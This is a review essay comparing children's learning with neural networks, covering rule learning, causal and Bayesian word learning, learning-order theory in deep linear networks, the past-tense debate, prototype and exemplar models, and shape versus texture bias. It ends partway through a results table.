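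Wilson is right that networks didn't require a new theory of generalization. But the formula applies to a network after training and doesn't explain why training produces compressible networks. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem more strongly biased toward simple solutions. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) points to rigorous results on how a model can fit its data perfectly and still generalize, but those results cover relatively simple models such as linear regression, under explicit conditions.

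Goodman's problem also applies here, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. A network's bias helps only because what is simple for a network tends to be simple in the world as well. Explaining which trends a network learns first also requires considering the learner's preferences along with the examples.

### Abstract rules

One proposal is that children bring to the examples an ability to learn rules that apply to any item. In *Rule learning by seven-month-old infants*, Marcus, Vijayan and colleagues (1999) played babies two minutes of three-syllable sequences that all followed one pattern. For some babies the pattern was ABA, as in "ga ti ga," and for others it was ABB, as in "ga ti ti." In the test, every syllable was new. The babies listened longer to sequences with the unfamiliar pattern, such as "wo fe fe" after training on ABA.

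Transitional probabilities can't explain this, because "wo" and "fe" had never occurred before. Simple networks also fail, and the training rule for a logistic unit shows why. The rule changes each weight in proportion to its input. If each syllable has its own input, the input for "wo" is zero throughout training, so its weights never change. The network therefore learns about "ga" and "ti" but nothing about sequences in general.

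Seidenberg and Elman (1999) replied that babies bring months of experience to the laboratory. They first trained a network to tell whether successive syllables were the same or different, and it could then extend the pattern to new syllables. Marcus objected that they had supplied the rule themselves by giving the network the same-or-different answers. Gervain, Macagno and colleagues (2008), in *The neonate brain detects speech structure*, found that newborns' brains already respond differently to sequences with a repeated syllable. So the seven-month-olds may have relied on a built-in detector for repetition rather than a general ability to learn rules.

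Marcus's argument was strong against the networks of its time. As late as 2022, the notes from Carnegie Mellon still described abstract rules as a serious difficulty for networks, using the example of checkers on a nine-by-nine board. A person would hesitate and then play, but a network trained on the usual board would need complete retraining. Lake and Baroni's network has since come close to learning such rules, though only after extensive training on similar tasks.

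### Causal models

Another proposal is that children learn how things work. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake and colleagues contrast recognizing patterns with building models that explain them. Their best-known example is the video game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. A network trained on about 924 hours of play did less than a tenth as well as a person with two hours of practice. A person who understands the game can immediately switch to a new goal, such as losing as quickly as possible.

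The numbers are now out of date. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a system on two hours of play per game, and its average score over 26 games was above the human level. But the system learns to predict how the game will respond to its moves, so its success partly supports Lake and colleagues' view that a learner needs a model.

In Scientific American, Gopnik describes an email from an unfamiliar journal inviting her to write an article. The email had none of the usual signs of spam, but she knew that some publishers charge authors, that academics are eager to publish, and that her work had nothing to do with the journal's subject. Her model of why people send such emails, which is knowledge about the generating process, let her work out from one example that it was probably a scam.

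In *Causal learning mechanisms in very young children*, Gopnik, Sobel and colleagues (2001) tested whether children reason about causes, using a machine that lit up and played music when certain blocks, called "blickets," were on it. In one condition, block A set it off alone, block B alone did nothing, and A and B together set it off twice. In the other, A alone set it off three times, while B alone did nothing the first time and then set it off twice. In both conditions, the machine played two of the three times B was on it. Three- and four-year-olds were much more likely to call B a blicket in the second condition.

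The children were not just counting how often B and the music went together. But a simple unit that adds up one weight for each block can make the same distinction they did. In the first condition, weights of 1 for A and 0 for B predict every trial correctly. In the second, weights of 1 for A and 2/3 for B give the lowest average squared error. The result is therefore evidence against learning by counting co-occurrences, but it is compatible with learning by minimizing a loss.

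A causal model is more useful when the learner wants to change something. A rooster's crow predicts the dawn, but waking the rooster at midnight doesn't make the dawn come earlier. A learner who wakes the rooster will discover this, but one who only listens may never do so. Hasson and colleagues could accept this, since they note that most artificial networks cannot act on their surroundings and suggest giving them bodies. A learner might then learn about causes by direct fit to the results of its own actions. If so, the disagreement is partly about which examples a learner gets, and not only about how it learns from them.

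### Bayesian word learning

*Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) proposes that children weigh hypotheses about what a word means. Suppose a child knows of 100 dogs, 10 of them Dalmatians, and hears someone call a Dalmatian a "fep." The word could mean either "Dalmatian" or "dog." Before seeing any examples, she considers "dog" 20 times as likely, because people usually name things at that level.

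She also assumes that the speaker picks examples at random from the things the word covers. If "fep" means "dog," the chance of picking this particular Dalmatian is 1/100. If it means "Dalmatian," the chance is 1/10. Each further Dalmatian multiplies the odds again in the same way:

odds of "dog" over "Dalmatian" = 20 × (10/100)ⁿ.

| Dalmatians called "fep" | Odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 to 1 for "dog" |
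| 1 | 2 to 1 for "dog" |
| 2 | 5 to 1 for "Dalmatian" |
| 3 | 50 to 1 for "Dalmatian" |

If a learner sees three Dalmatians, each called a "fep," this suggests that the word means "Dalmatian," because it would be a suspicious coincidence for all three examples to be Dalmatians if the word meant "dog." A single poodle called a "fep" would rule out "Dalmatian." As this reasoning predicts, Xu and Tenenbaum found that adults and three- and four-year-olds were much less willing to extend a word to other kinds of dog after seeing three Dalmatians than after seeing one.

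The logistic unit would do the opposite. If its only examples are Dalmatians labeled "fep," each one raises its output for anything with similar features, so it becomes steadily more likely to label a poodle a fep. To behave like the children, a network needs another source of information, such as mismatched examples in contrastive training or a prior like the one McCoy and Griffiths gave theirs.

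Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) challenged the finding. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when people saw the three examples one after another instead of side by side, which a Bayesian calculation does not predict. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still suspicious*, ran 12 experiments with 600 adults and reproduced both sets of results. They concluded that the order of the trials caused the difference, and that the effect still occurs when examples come one at a time.

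A more general weakness is that someone has to supply the hypotheses and the prior odds. Gopnik, who favors Bayesian models of how children learn, acknowledges that setting out the right hypotheses takes a lot of work up front. A modeler who is free to choose the prior can also fit a wide range of results. For example, with prior odds of 2,000 to 1 for "dog," "dog" would still be ahead at 2 to 1 after three Dalmatians.

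The assumption about how the speaker picks examples can be tested separately. If a father names whichever dog walks past, three Dalmatians are no more likely under one meaning than under the other, and the odds stay at 20 to 1 for "dog." In *Sensitivity to sampling in Bayesian word learning*, also from 2007, Xu and Tenenbaum had either the teacher or the child choose the second and third examples. Children extended the word more narrowly when the teacher chose them. The average loss in the training formula depends only on the objects and their labels, so a network that minimizes it would treat the two cases identically unless its input also included who chose the examples.

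## The order in which distinctions are learned

The children who heard a Dalmatian called a "fep" could already tell Dalmatians from other dogs. Infants seem to start with coarser distinctions. In *Concept formation in infancy*, Mandler and McDonough (1993) handed infants small models of animals and vehicles, one at a time. By nine months, infants who had examined several animals spent longer examining a vehicle than another animal. They also separated birds from airplanes, despite their similar outlines. But after examining several dogs, they didn't treat a fish or a rabbit as new.

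Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, describe this broad-to-narrow order as the general finding of research on children's concepts. But whether the order appears depends on what researchers measure. Infants of three or four months who have looked at photographs of cats will look longer at a dog than at a new cat, and a dozen categories can be distinguished in brain scans of two-month-olds. So the order concerns which differences infants treat as important rather than which ones they can see.

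### A network that separates plants from animals first

In *Are theories necessary to constrain concepts?*, Rogers and McClelland (2000) trained a network on facts about 21 plants and animals. Given an item and a type of question, such as "canary" and "can," the network learned to output the correct properties, here "grow," "move," "fly" and "sing." Its weights started small and random, so at first it represented all the items in nearly the same way. During training, the representations of plants and animals moved apart first, and those of finer groups separated later.

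In the network's training data, most plants had leaves but the pine did not. After 150 corrections on this point, the network's output still strongly indicated that the pine had leaves. Its representation of the pine was so close to those of the other plants that whatever it learned about them carried over to the pine. The error disappeared once the pine's representation had separated from theirs.

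Children make similar claims. Rogers and McClelland describe a three-year-old who looked at a picture of an echidna, a spiny egg-laying mammal, and said it could walk down a hill because it had feet. When asked to point to the feet, the child couldn't see any.

### Why strong patterns come first

A simulation can show that a network learns in this order, but not why. Saxe and colleagues found the reason by studying a network simple enough to solve exactly. It has two layers of weights and no sigmoid or similar function between them, so its output is

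ŷ = W₂W₁x,

where x identifies an item, W₁ and W₂ are the two layers of weights, and ŷ is the network's prediction of the item's properties. Their example uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. In this slightly fuller version, 1 means that the item has the property:

| | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
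| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition splits any such table into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across the items with a pattern across the properties, and its strength, s, measures how much of the table it accounts for. All the modes added together give the original table.

| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Strength |
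|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | + | + | + | + | 2.65 |
| Animal or plant | + | + | − | − | 1.73 |
| Bird or fish | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tree or flower | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1 |

The animal-or-plant mode is stronger than the two below it because it involves all four items and more of the properties.

Let a be how much of a mode the network has learned so far, from almost 0 up to s. It is the product of a weight in the first layer and a weight in the second. Gradient descent changes each of these weights in proportion to the other one and to the remaining error, s − a. If the two weights start out equal, this gives

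τ × (rate of change of a) = 2a(s − a),

where τ sets the time scale. Starting from a small value a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s·exp(2st/τ) / (exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀).

Setting a(t) to s/2 gives the time at which the network has learned half of the mode:

t = (τ/2s) × ln(s/a₀ − 1).

If τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, the time is ln(3,999)/8, or about 1.04, for a mode of strength 4, and ln(999)/2, or about 3.45, for a mode of strength 1.

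| Share of the mode learned | Strength 4 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | t = 0.76 | t = 2.35 |
| 50% | t = 1.04 | t = 3.45 |
| 90% | t = 1.31 | t = 4.55 |

By the time the network has learned 90% of the strong mode, it has learned about 1% of the weak one. In data organized like a family tree, broad distinctions are the strongest modes, so the network learns them first.

The same equation explains why learning comes in sudden stages. Progress is proportional to a, so a mode that the network has barely begun to learn grows very slowly at first, then speeds up, and levels off as the error shrinks. Smaller starting weights delay the transition without slowing it. With a₀ at one millionth, the strong mode reaches its halfway point at about 1.90 instead of 1.04, but still takes 0.55 to go from 10% to 90%. An observer would see almost no change for a long time and then an abrupt improvement,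 even though the examples and the training rule had stayed the same.

In a network with a single layer of weights, progress on each mode depends only on the remaining error, so the network reaches the halfway point of every mode at about t = 0.69, whatever the mode's strength. This network can represent exactly the same tables as the deeper one, so the difference in learning order comes entirely from depth.

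The modes also explain errors like predicting that a pine has leaves. For "the salmon flies," the first two modes in the table contribute +0.25 each and the bird-or-fish mode contributes −0.5, for a correct total of 0. Because the network learns the bird-or-fish mode last, its prediction that a salmon flies rises to about 0.38 at t = 2.6, with the same τ and a₀, before falling back toward 0.

### What the linear network leaves out

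Saxe and colleagues had to assume small starting weights, slow learning and inputs that don't resemble one another, so that the canary's input is no more like the salmon's than like the oak's. Because the input also identifies the item from the start, the network learns facts about things it can already recognize, whereas an infant has to learn to recognize them too. Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that a linear network can't explain how people work out causes, take context into account, or keep track of who did what to whom.

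Names are an apparent exception to the broad-to-narrow order. Children usually learn "dog" before "animal" or "poodle." Saxe and colleagues point out that naming comes later than the distinctions infants make before they can talk, and that adults use some names much more often than others. Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because people often learn middle-level categories first even in experiments that control for it. The theory can accommodate this, because if the middle-level groups differ sharply enough from one another, the middle level has the strongest modes and the network learns it first. The theory predicts that the network learns strong distinctions before weak ones, but whether the strong ones are also the broad ones depends on the data.

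### The past-tense debate

In the 1980s, psychologists were already using English verbs to argue about the order of learning. Many children first say "went" correctly, then start saying "goed," and later return to "went." Linguists call the error overregularization and the dip in accuracy a U-shaped curve. The obvious explanation is that the child memorizes "went," then discovers the rule "add -ed" and applies it too widely.

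In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland reported that a network without any such rule did the same thing. The network learned to turn the sounds of a verb's stem into the sounds of its past tense. They first trained it on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, which it learned well. When they added 410 more, most of them regular, it began to overregularize irregular verbs it had previously got right, then gradually recovered.

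Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the researchers had produced the dip themselves. The share of regular verbs in the training data had jumped from 20% to 80% just before it, and there is no similar jump in what children hear. The network also did poorly on new verbs, getting about 67% of stems right, according to *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025). Some of its errors were unlike anything a child says, such as "membled" as the past tense of "mail." Pinker and Prince argued that people use a rule for regular verbs and memory for irregular ones, and say "goed" when they don't recall "went" in time.

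Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, trained recurrent networks on a fixed set of verbs, with no jump in the share of regular ones. Individual irregular verbs still switched back and forth between correct and overregularized forms during training. This may be closer to what children do than a single large dip in accuracy, since earlier researchers had observed the same switching in children. The dip in children is also small. In a 1992 study of the speech of 83 children, Gary Marcus and colleagues found that a typical child overregularized only about 2.5% of irregular past tenses.

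Invented verbs are a harder test, because nobody can have memorized their past tenses. *Are we there yet?* (2019) concluded that there was too little evidence to call such networks good models of how people inflect verbs. *How do we get there?* (2022) tested transformers and also found only a weak correlation between their answers and people's. The transformers did well on unseen regular verbs, but their performance depended heavily on how many different regular verbs were in the training data.

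The remaining disagreement is mainly about this dependence on frequency. If a network extends "-ed" to new verbs because most verbs take it, it should fail in languages where the default pattern is rare. German speakers add "-s" to form the plural of many unfamiliar nouns, although few German nouns take it. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) argues that children overregularize a pattern regardless of how common it is, and that neural networks have failed to reproduce this in forty years.

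Exceptions also differ in how much trouble they cause a network. In *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026), one type of irregular Japanese verb made up less than 1% of the data but caused 30% to 43% of the remaining errors. Removing that type improved performance on new verbs more than removing every irregular verb did.

The retests have weakened the argument that children say "goed" because they have learned a rule. A network with no separate rule can make the same error, for much the same reason that it wrongly predicts that a pine has leaves. In both cases, it applies a common pattern to an exception it hasn't yet learned to distinguish. But a learner with a rule and an imperfect memory would also make the error, so we can't tell from the error which kind of learner a child is.

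### Which words come first

Vocabulary allows a more direct comparison, because parents' reports show when children start to say each of hundreds of words. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) tracked how four language models learned 611 of these words during training. They measured surprisal, which is a model's loss on a word where that word occurs. They counted a word as learned once the model's surprisal on it had fallen halfway from chance to its lowest value. For children, they used the age at which half of them said the word.

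| | Children | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in order explained by frequency alone | 1% | 91% to 94% |
| Concrete words | Earlier | No clear effect |
| Nouns | Before verbs and adjectives | After verbs and adjectives in two models, no clear effect in the others |
| Longer words | Later | Earlier |
| Words that occur in longer sentences | Later | Later in three of the four models |

Hearing a word often can still help a child learn it, despite the 1% figure. Children start saying extremely common words like "the" late, which hides the effect of frequency on other words. Even so, the models learn words almost in order of frequency, while children learn them in a very different order.

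These models had learned from books and Wikipedia, so the difference might have come from the text. *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt, 2025) therefore included models trained only on speech to children. It also used nine measures of when a model has learned a word, some of which check that the model doesn't expect the word where it doesn't belong. The correlation between the models' order of learning and the children's was at most 0.31 on any measure, and many correlations were near zero or negative. The models trained on speech to children matched the children's order no better than the others did, though they also had the least text.

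More recently, Feng and Frank (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, after training small models on transcripts from children's homes. Once they accounted for frequency, concreteness and word class, knowing the order in which a model learned words did not improve predictions of when children learn them. The agents trained on the First 1,000 Days recordings did learn nouns in roughly the same order as the children, but that test favored common words.

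The pace differs as well. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted growth curves to repeated vocabulary reports on 1,841 children. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow with age t as

odds ∝ t^κ.

If κ is 1, each hour of experience adds as much as the one before. Frank's estimates for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. With κ at 10.6, the odds rise about 74-fold between 16 and 24 months, whereas with κ at 1 they would rise by half. For language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, κ was close to 1. The evidence comes from curve fitting and from parents' reports, which also reflect how much a child talks. Acceleration alone can't explain the difference in order, because speeding up every word equally would leave the order unchanged, but it does suggest that the learner changes over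 time. For example, a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can pick up "ibex" on one trip to the zoo.

Unlike these models, a child can also see and hold objects such as balls, which probably helps explain why concrete nouns come early. She also has to pronounce her words and starts by saying them one at a time, so "the" may come late partly because it is useless alone. These differences would remain even if a text model were trained on exactly the words she hears.

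### Starting small

If children find simple things easier at first, a network might benefit from being limited in the same way. Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language, such as "boys who chase dogs see girls." When the network was trained on the full language from the start, it failed to learn even its training sentences. It could match a verb to a distant subject but then fail to match another verb to a much closer one.

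Elman then divided training into five phases of 10,000 sentences each. The first had only simple sentences, and the share with relative clauses rose by a quarter in each phase until every sentence had one. The network now learned the language and could handle new sentences. But adults don't wait until a child is ready before using relative clauses, so Elman tried a more realistic version. He gave the network the full language throughout but erased its memory after every three or four words. He lengthened this interval in stages and finally stopped erasing the memory. The network again succeeded, although the first stage took 12 passes through the data instead of five.

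Elman's explanation is appealing because it treats a child's limited memory as an advantage. A learner who can hold only a few words in mind has to learn short, simple patterns first, and these then help with longer ones.

The result has not held up well. In *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, Douglas Rohde and David Plaut (1999) found that similar networks could learn such languages when trained on the full language from the start, and usually did better that way. The advantage of starting with the full language grew when they made the language more realistic by restricting which nouns could go with which verbs. They thought Elman's network might have failed because its starting weights were too small. That fits the linear network's learning curve, which stays nearly flat for longer when the starting weights are smaller.

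Results from language models don't support the idea. Frank notes that arranging children's input by age or simplicity doesn't improve the models. Simple input may leave out something a model needs. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) describes work on German in which complex constructions helped models learn syntax, while fragments helped them learn words. A short memory may still help children, whose memory limits differ from those of a network whose memory is periodically erased, but Elman's simulations no longer give much reason to think so.

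### What a shared order is evidence for

When a child and a network learn things in the same order, the cause may be the data. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) trained models that differed only in their training text and compared how early they learned verb meanings and syntax. Models trained on speech to children learned verb meanings furthest ahead of syntax, while models trained on written text learned the two closer together.

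Very different learners can also agree because they have learned from the same data, so their agreement doesn't show that they learn in the same way. Feng and Frank trained neural networks on the speech around individual children and tested each network on speech from the other children's homes. They repeated this with a program that only counts sequences of up to five words. The two methods agreed closely on which homes were good preparation for which others, with a correlation of 0.91.

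Yet the order can't come from the data alone, because the network with one layer of weights learns every distinction at once from the same table as the deep network. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, found a similar contrast with a full-sized language model, GPT-2. They tracked what it predicted would follow verbs of giving, such as "sell," and verbs of motion, such as "walk." Its predictions began to differ between the two classes about 50 training steps before they differed between verbs within a class. A program that counted which words occur with each verb in the same text picked up the peculiarities of single verbs first.

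GPT-2 also learned several kinds of grammatical pattern in the same order in each of three training runs, with relative clauses last. Jian and Manning note that this is roughly the order expected in children, but they warn that it might only reflect how common each pattern is. So a shared order can rule out some mechanisms, such as pure counting or a single layer of weights, but it leaves many others possible. In children, the order might also be innate. *A Computational Operationalisation of Competing Maturational Theories of Syntactic Development* (2026) sets out to simulate theories in which some grammatical categories become available only at certain ages, whatever the child has heard.

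A difference in order is just as hard to interpret. The children and the language models learned words in different orders, but they also learned from different information. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) argues that language models work on different principles from infants learning syntax, which may well be true, but the word lists can't establish it.

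A better test would control the data and reverse the usual pattern, making the narrow distinctions stronger than the broad ones. Saxe and colleagues describe sets of items with this structure, and their theory predicts that a deep network will learn the narrow distinctions first. An experimenter could invent such a set of creatures and teach it to both children and networks. If the children still learned the broad distinctions first, that order would have to come from something they brought to the task.

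## How each learner extends a category to new cases

A child who knows dogs and cats will eventually meet an animal that looks a little like both. In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues found that most everyday categories have no defining features. Their members have only a family resemblance, meaning that each shares some features with some of the others. This challenged psychologists' earlier assumption that people check new cases against a definition. The prototype account, which grew out of that work, holds that a person stores a representation of one typical dog, often an average of the dogs she has met, and compares the new animal with it. According to the rival exemplar account, she compares the animal with her stored memories of all the individual dogs.

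### Comparing a new case with remembered ones

Hutchinson, Little and Osth (2026), in *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory*, set out both accounts as equations. In both, similarity falls off exponentially with distance, d, which measures how much two things differ:

similarity = exp(−d).

In the exemplar model, the probability that a person puts a new case in category A rather than B is

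P(A) = (summed similarity to A's examples) / (summed similarity to the examples of both categories).

Suppose the girl in the park remembers one dog and one cat, and the new animal is at distance 1 from the dog and 3 from the cat. Its similarity to the dog is exp(−1), or 0.37, and its similarity to the cat is exp(−3), or 0.05. The probability that she calls it a dog is 0.37/(0.37 + 0.05), or about 0.88. This equals σ(3 − 1), the logistic unit's function applied to the difference between the two distances.

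*Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* points out that the nearest memories count the most. A second remembered cat at distance 3 would lower the probability of "dog" only to 0.79, and it would take eight such cats to outweigh the one dog.

With a single example in each category, the prototype model gives the same answer, because the average of one example is that example. The models differ on exceptions, such as those in an experiment that Hutchinson and colleagues reanalyzed. People learned to sort 14 nonsense words into two categories. Most words in category A differed from "gafuzi" by at most one letter, and most words in category B differed from "livamo" by at most one. One exception was "livazo", which belonged to A even though it differs from "livamo" by only one letter.

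If each differing letter adds 1 to the distance, "livazo" is at distance 5 from the A prototype and 1 from the B prototype, so the prototype model gives it a probability of σ(1 − 5), or 0.02, of ending up in A. In the exemplar model, a person who has studied "livazo" remembers it as an A word at distance 0, with a similarity of 1. She also remembers "livamo" at distance 1 and five other B words at distance 2. The similarities of these six B words add up to about 1.04, so she gets "livazo" right about half the time. If she is more sensitive to differences, so that each letter adds 2, she gets it right about 80% of the time, while the prototype model does even worse.

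In an experiment by Devraj, Griffiths and Zhang (2024), people got better at the exceptions when words recurred at a steady rate, which a pure prototype model cannot explain. They got worse again when the gaps between appearances of a word grew longer. Devraj and colleagues thought people were falling back on prototypes as individual words stopped being useful. Hutchinson and colleagues reply that ordinary forgetting of individual words is enough to explain the decline. They acknowledge that a mixture of prototypes and exemplars fits the data equally well, but prefer forgetting because it is simpler.

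Prototype and exemplar models are harder to tell apart when people categorize photographs. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, collected 511,400 judgments from 2,570 people on 10,000 of the CIFAR-10 photographs. They measured the distance between photographs using representations from neural networks and other machine-learning methods. The choice of representation made a much bigger difference than the choice between prototype and exemplar models, which predicted people's choices about equally well in the best representations. Prototype models may have done as well because pictures of trucks and frogs include few exceptions like "livazo."

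The prototype model is also closer to a neural network than it looks. Battleday and colleagues use squared distances. If a case has the value y on some feature and the two prototypes have the values a and b, the difference between the squared distances is

(y − b)² − (y − a)² = 2(a − b)y + b² − a².

Subtracting a new case y's squared distance to one prototype from its squared distance to another cancels the y² terms. This leaves y multiplied by a weight, plus a constant, which is the sum a logistic unit computes. The last layer of an image classifier can therefore be read as a comparison with prototypes, although gradient descent chooses whatever weights lower the loss and does not average the examples. So a child and a network could apply nearly the same rule to a new animal and still classify it differently if they measure distance on different features.

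### Which features count

The models of human categorization allow for this with attention weights:

d = c × Σ wₘ|xₘ − yₘ|,

where xₘ and yₘ are the values of two things on feature m, wₘ is the attention a person pays to that feature, and c is her sensitivity to differences. The attention weights add up to 1.

Suppose someone sees a picture of a cat with elephant skin instead of fur. It matches her remembered cats in shape and her remembered elephants in texture. If c is 5 and she gives shape a weight of 0.8 and texture 0.2, the picture is at distance 1 from the cats and 4 from the elephants. With one memory of each, she says "cat" with a probability of 0.95. If she swaps the weights, the probability falls to 0.05.

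People find it easier to learn a category that depends on one feature than one that combines several. Early networks with a single middle layer learned both kinds equally easily, which made them seem poor models of how people learn. Hanson, Caglar and Hanson (2018), in *Attentional Bias in Human Category Learning*, found that a network with three middle layers learned the one-feature category faster, as people do, without built-in attention weights. The single-layer network also did so when the examples were realistic faces instead of simple rectangles. A human-like preference for using few features can therefore come from the network's depth or from the examples.

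Children also prefer particular features. In *The importance of shape in early lexical learning* (1988), Landau, Smith and Jones taught two- and three-year-olds a new name for an object. The children extended the name to objects of the same shape, even when the size or texture differed. This preference, called the shape bias, seems to be at least partly learned. Smith and colleagues (2002) spent eight weeks teaching 17-month-olds names for categories defined by shape, and the children then began to extend other new names by shape as well. They had learned which shape went with each name, and also that objects with the same name tend to have the same shape.

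Neural networks can also learn a shape bias. Feinman and Lake (2018), whose work Qiu and Leong discuss, found that simple networks acquired one from a few examples and then learned new categories more efficiently.

Cacioli's *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) reports the opposite for small language models. He trained them on sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing," where "mundi" is the shape all blickets share. The models chose the right shape for every noun in their training, but scored only 50% to 52% on new nouns, where guessing gives 50%. However, the main test seems to have asked for the shape of a new kind of object, such as a dax, without giving an example. A child with a strong shape bias would also have to guess, since knowing that all daxes have the same shape does not tell her which shape it is. A better test would describe one dax and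 ask which features the next one will share.

### Texture in image networks

Image networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture rather than shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) made pictures in which the two conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. People call it a cat, but most of the networks labeled it an elephant. ResNet-50, a widely used network, typically classifies 70% to 80% of such pictures by texture, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025).

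A network of the same design can learn to prefer shape if its training pictures change. Firestone (2020) recounts in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that Geirhos and colleagues retrained their networks on pictures with swapped textures, so that only shape could identify the object. The networks then classified the cat correctly. Other researchers got a shape bias just by adding blur and color distortion to the training pictures. In ordinary photographs, texture is often enough to identify an animal, so the original training had not penalized the networks for relying on it.

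Results from current models are mixed. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still finds that standard image networks rely mainly on texture when texture and shape conflict. Its language-guided networks relied much more on shape. *BareBones* (2026) removes all color and texture and reports a "Texture Bias Cliff" in models that handle both images and text. But poor performance without texture does not show whether a model relies more on texture or shape when both are available.

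Part of the difficulty is the usual score:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

The score excludes answers that match neither cue. If a model's answers are "cat" ten times, "elephant" ten times and something irrelevant 80 times, it gets 50%, the same as a model that divides all 100 answers evenly between cat and elephant. *Visual Anagrams* uses a version that corrects for accuracy, but removing texture from the background raised ordinary networks' scores on it about as much as retraining them on altered textures did. Removing background texture leaves the object's shape intact, so it should hardly affect a measure of how well a model processes shape.

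*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) found that the test showed no clear shape preference in a family of models trained like CLIP, although earlier research had suggested that learning from captions encourages such a preference. The paper attributes this result to flaws in the test and proposes measuring sensitivity to shape and to texture separately. When measured this way, both sensitivities contributed to accuracy. The 2018 finding therefore holds for the networks and training that Geirhos and colleagues used, but we can no longer safely say that neural networks in general rely on texture where children rely on shape.

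The number of pictures children have seen can't fully explain how well they recognize distorted ones. Networks trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images do poorly on distorted pictures that adults recognize, and engineers have mostly fixed this by using far larger collections. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) found that children cope with distortion after seeing far fewer images than those collections contain.

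### Rules for a fair comparison

Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone knows, from performance, what she does in a particular test. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea what would happen, but they stare longer at an object that floats in midair than at one resting on a surface. They apparently know that things fall but lack the motor control to hold on to a toy. Firestone argues that in cases like the texture preference, researchers should look for similar explanations before they conclude that a network and a person work differently, and he proposes three rules.

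One way to compare people and networks more fairly is to give the networks human limits. Tiny changes to a picture of a cat, invisible to people, can make a network call it a dog. This difference may be less profound than it looks, because a network receives the exact value of every pixel, whereas a person sees the screen through an imperfect eye. When researchers placed a model of the retina in front of several networks, they had to make larger changes to fool the networks. These changes gave the cats visibly doglike features, and people who glimpsed the pictures also tended to see dogs.

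Another way to compare people with networks is to give people the same limits. Some networks confidently label a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle" because they have to choose from a fixed list and can't answer "some gray bars." When Zhou and Firestone gave people a choice of labels from the same list, people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

A comparison should fit the task to each learner. People can recognize an airplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops suddenly if the patch gets slightly smaller. Networks' accuracy fell gradually on the same patches, but the researchers had chosen those patches by testing people. On patches chosen by testing networks, the networks' accuracy also dropped suddenly.

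A difference that remains under a fair test is more likely to be a deep one. Firestone gives the example of judging whether two shapes are the same, a task on which nine networks did little better than guessing. Tartaglini and colleagues (2023) later found, however, that some pretrained networks can learn the relation and apply it to new shapes. A fair test can therefore show that particular networks lack an ability, but not that neural networks in general lack it.

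### Children and a network with the same objects

Qiu and Leong set out to follow Firestone's advice. Their shape result, 100% for children and 53% for a network, comes from a larger experiment with 24 children aged five to seven and ResNet-18, a small image network.

Over Zoom, each child learned six invented categories, such as "modis." Two were defined by shape, two by size and two by surface pattern. For each category, the child saw six pairs of objects, each for six seconds. With one, three or all six pairs, the experimenter said either "These are both modis" or "Only this is a modi." With the others, she just said "Look at these!" The child then tried to pick out the six modis from 12 new objects.

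For each feature, one category had well-aligned pairs and the other had poorly aligned pairs. A modi and a non-modi in a well-aligned pair differed only in the feature that mattered. In a poorly aligned pair they also differed in other ways, so a big red modi might appear next to a small blue object of another shape. Two modis in a poorly aligned pair also shared a color, which was a false clue.

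| Feature and alignment | Children, 1 label | 3 labels | 6 labels | Network, 1 label | 3 labels | 6 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, good | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Shape, poor | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Size, good | 0.69 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Size, poor | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pattern, good | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
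| Pattern, poor | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

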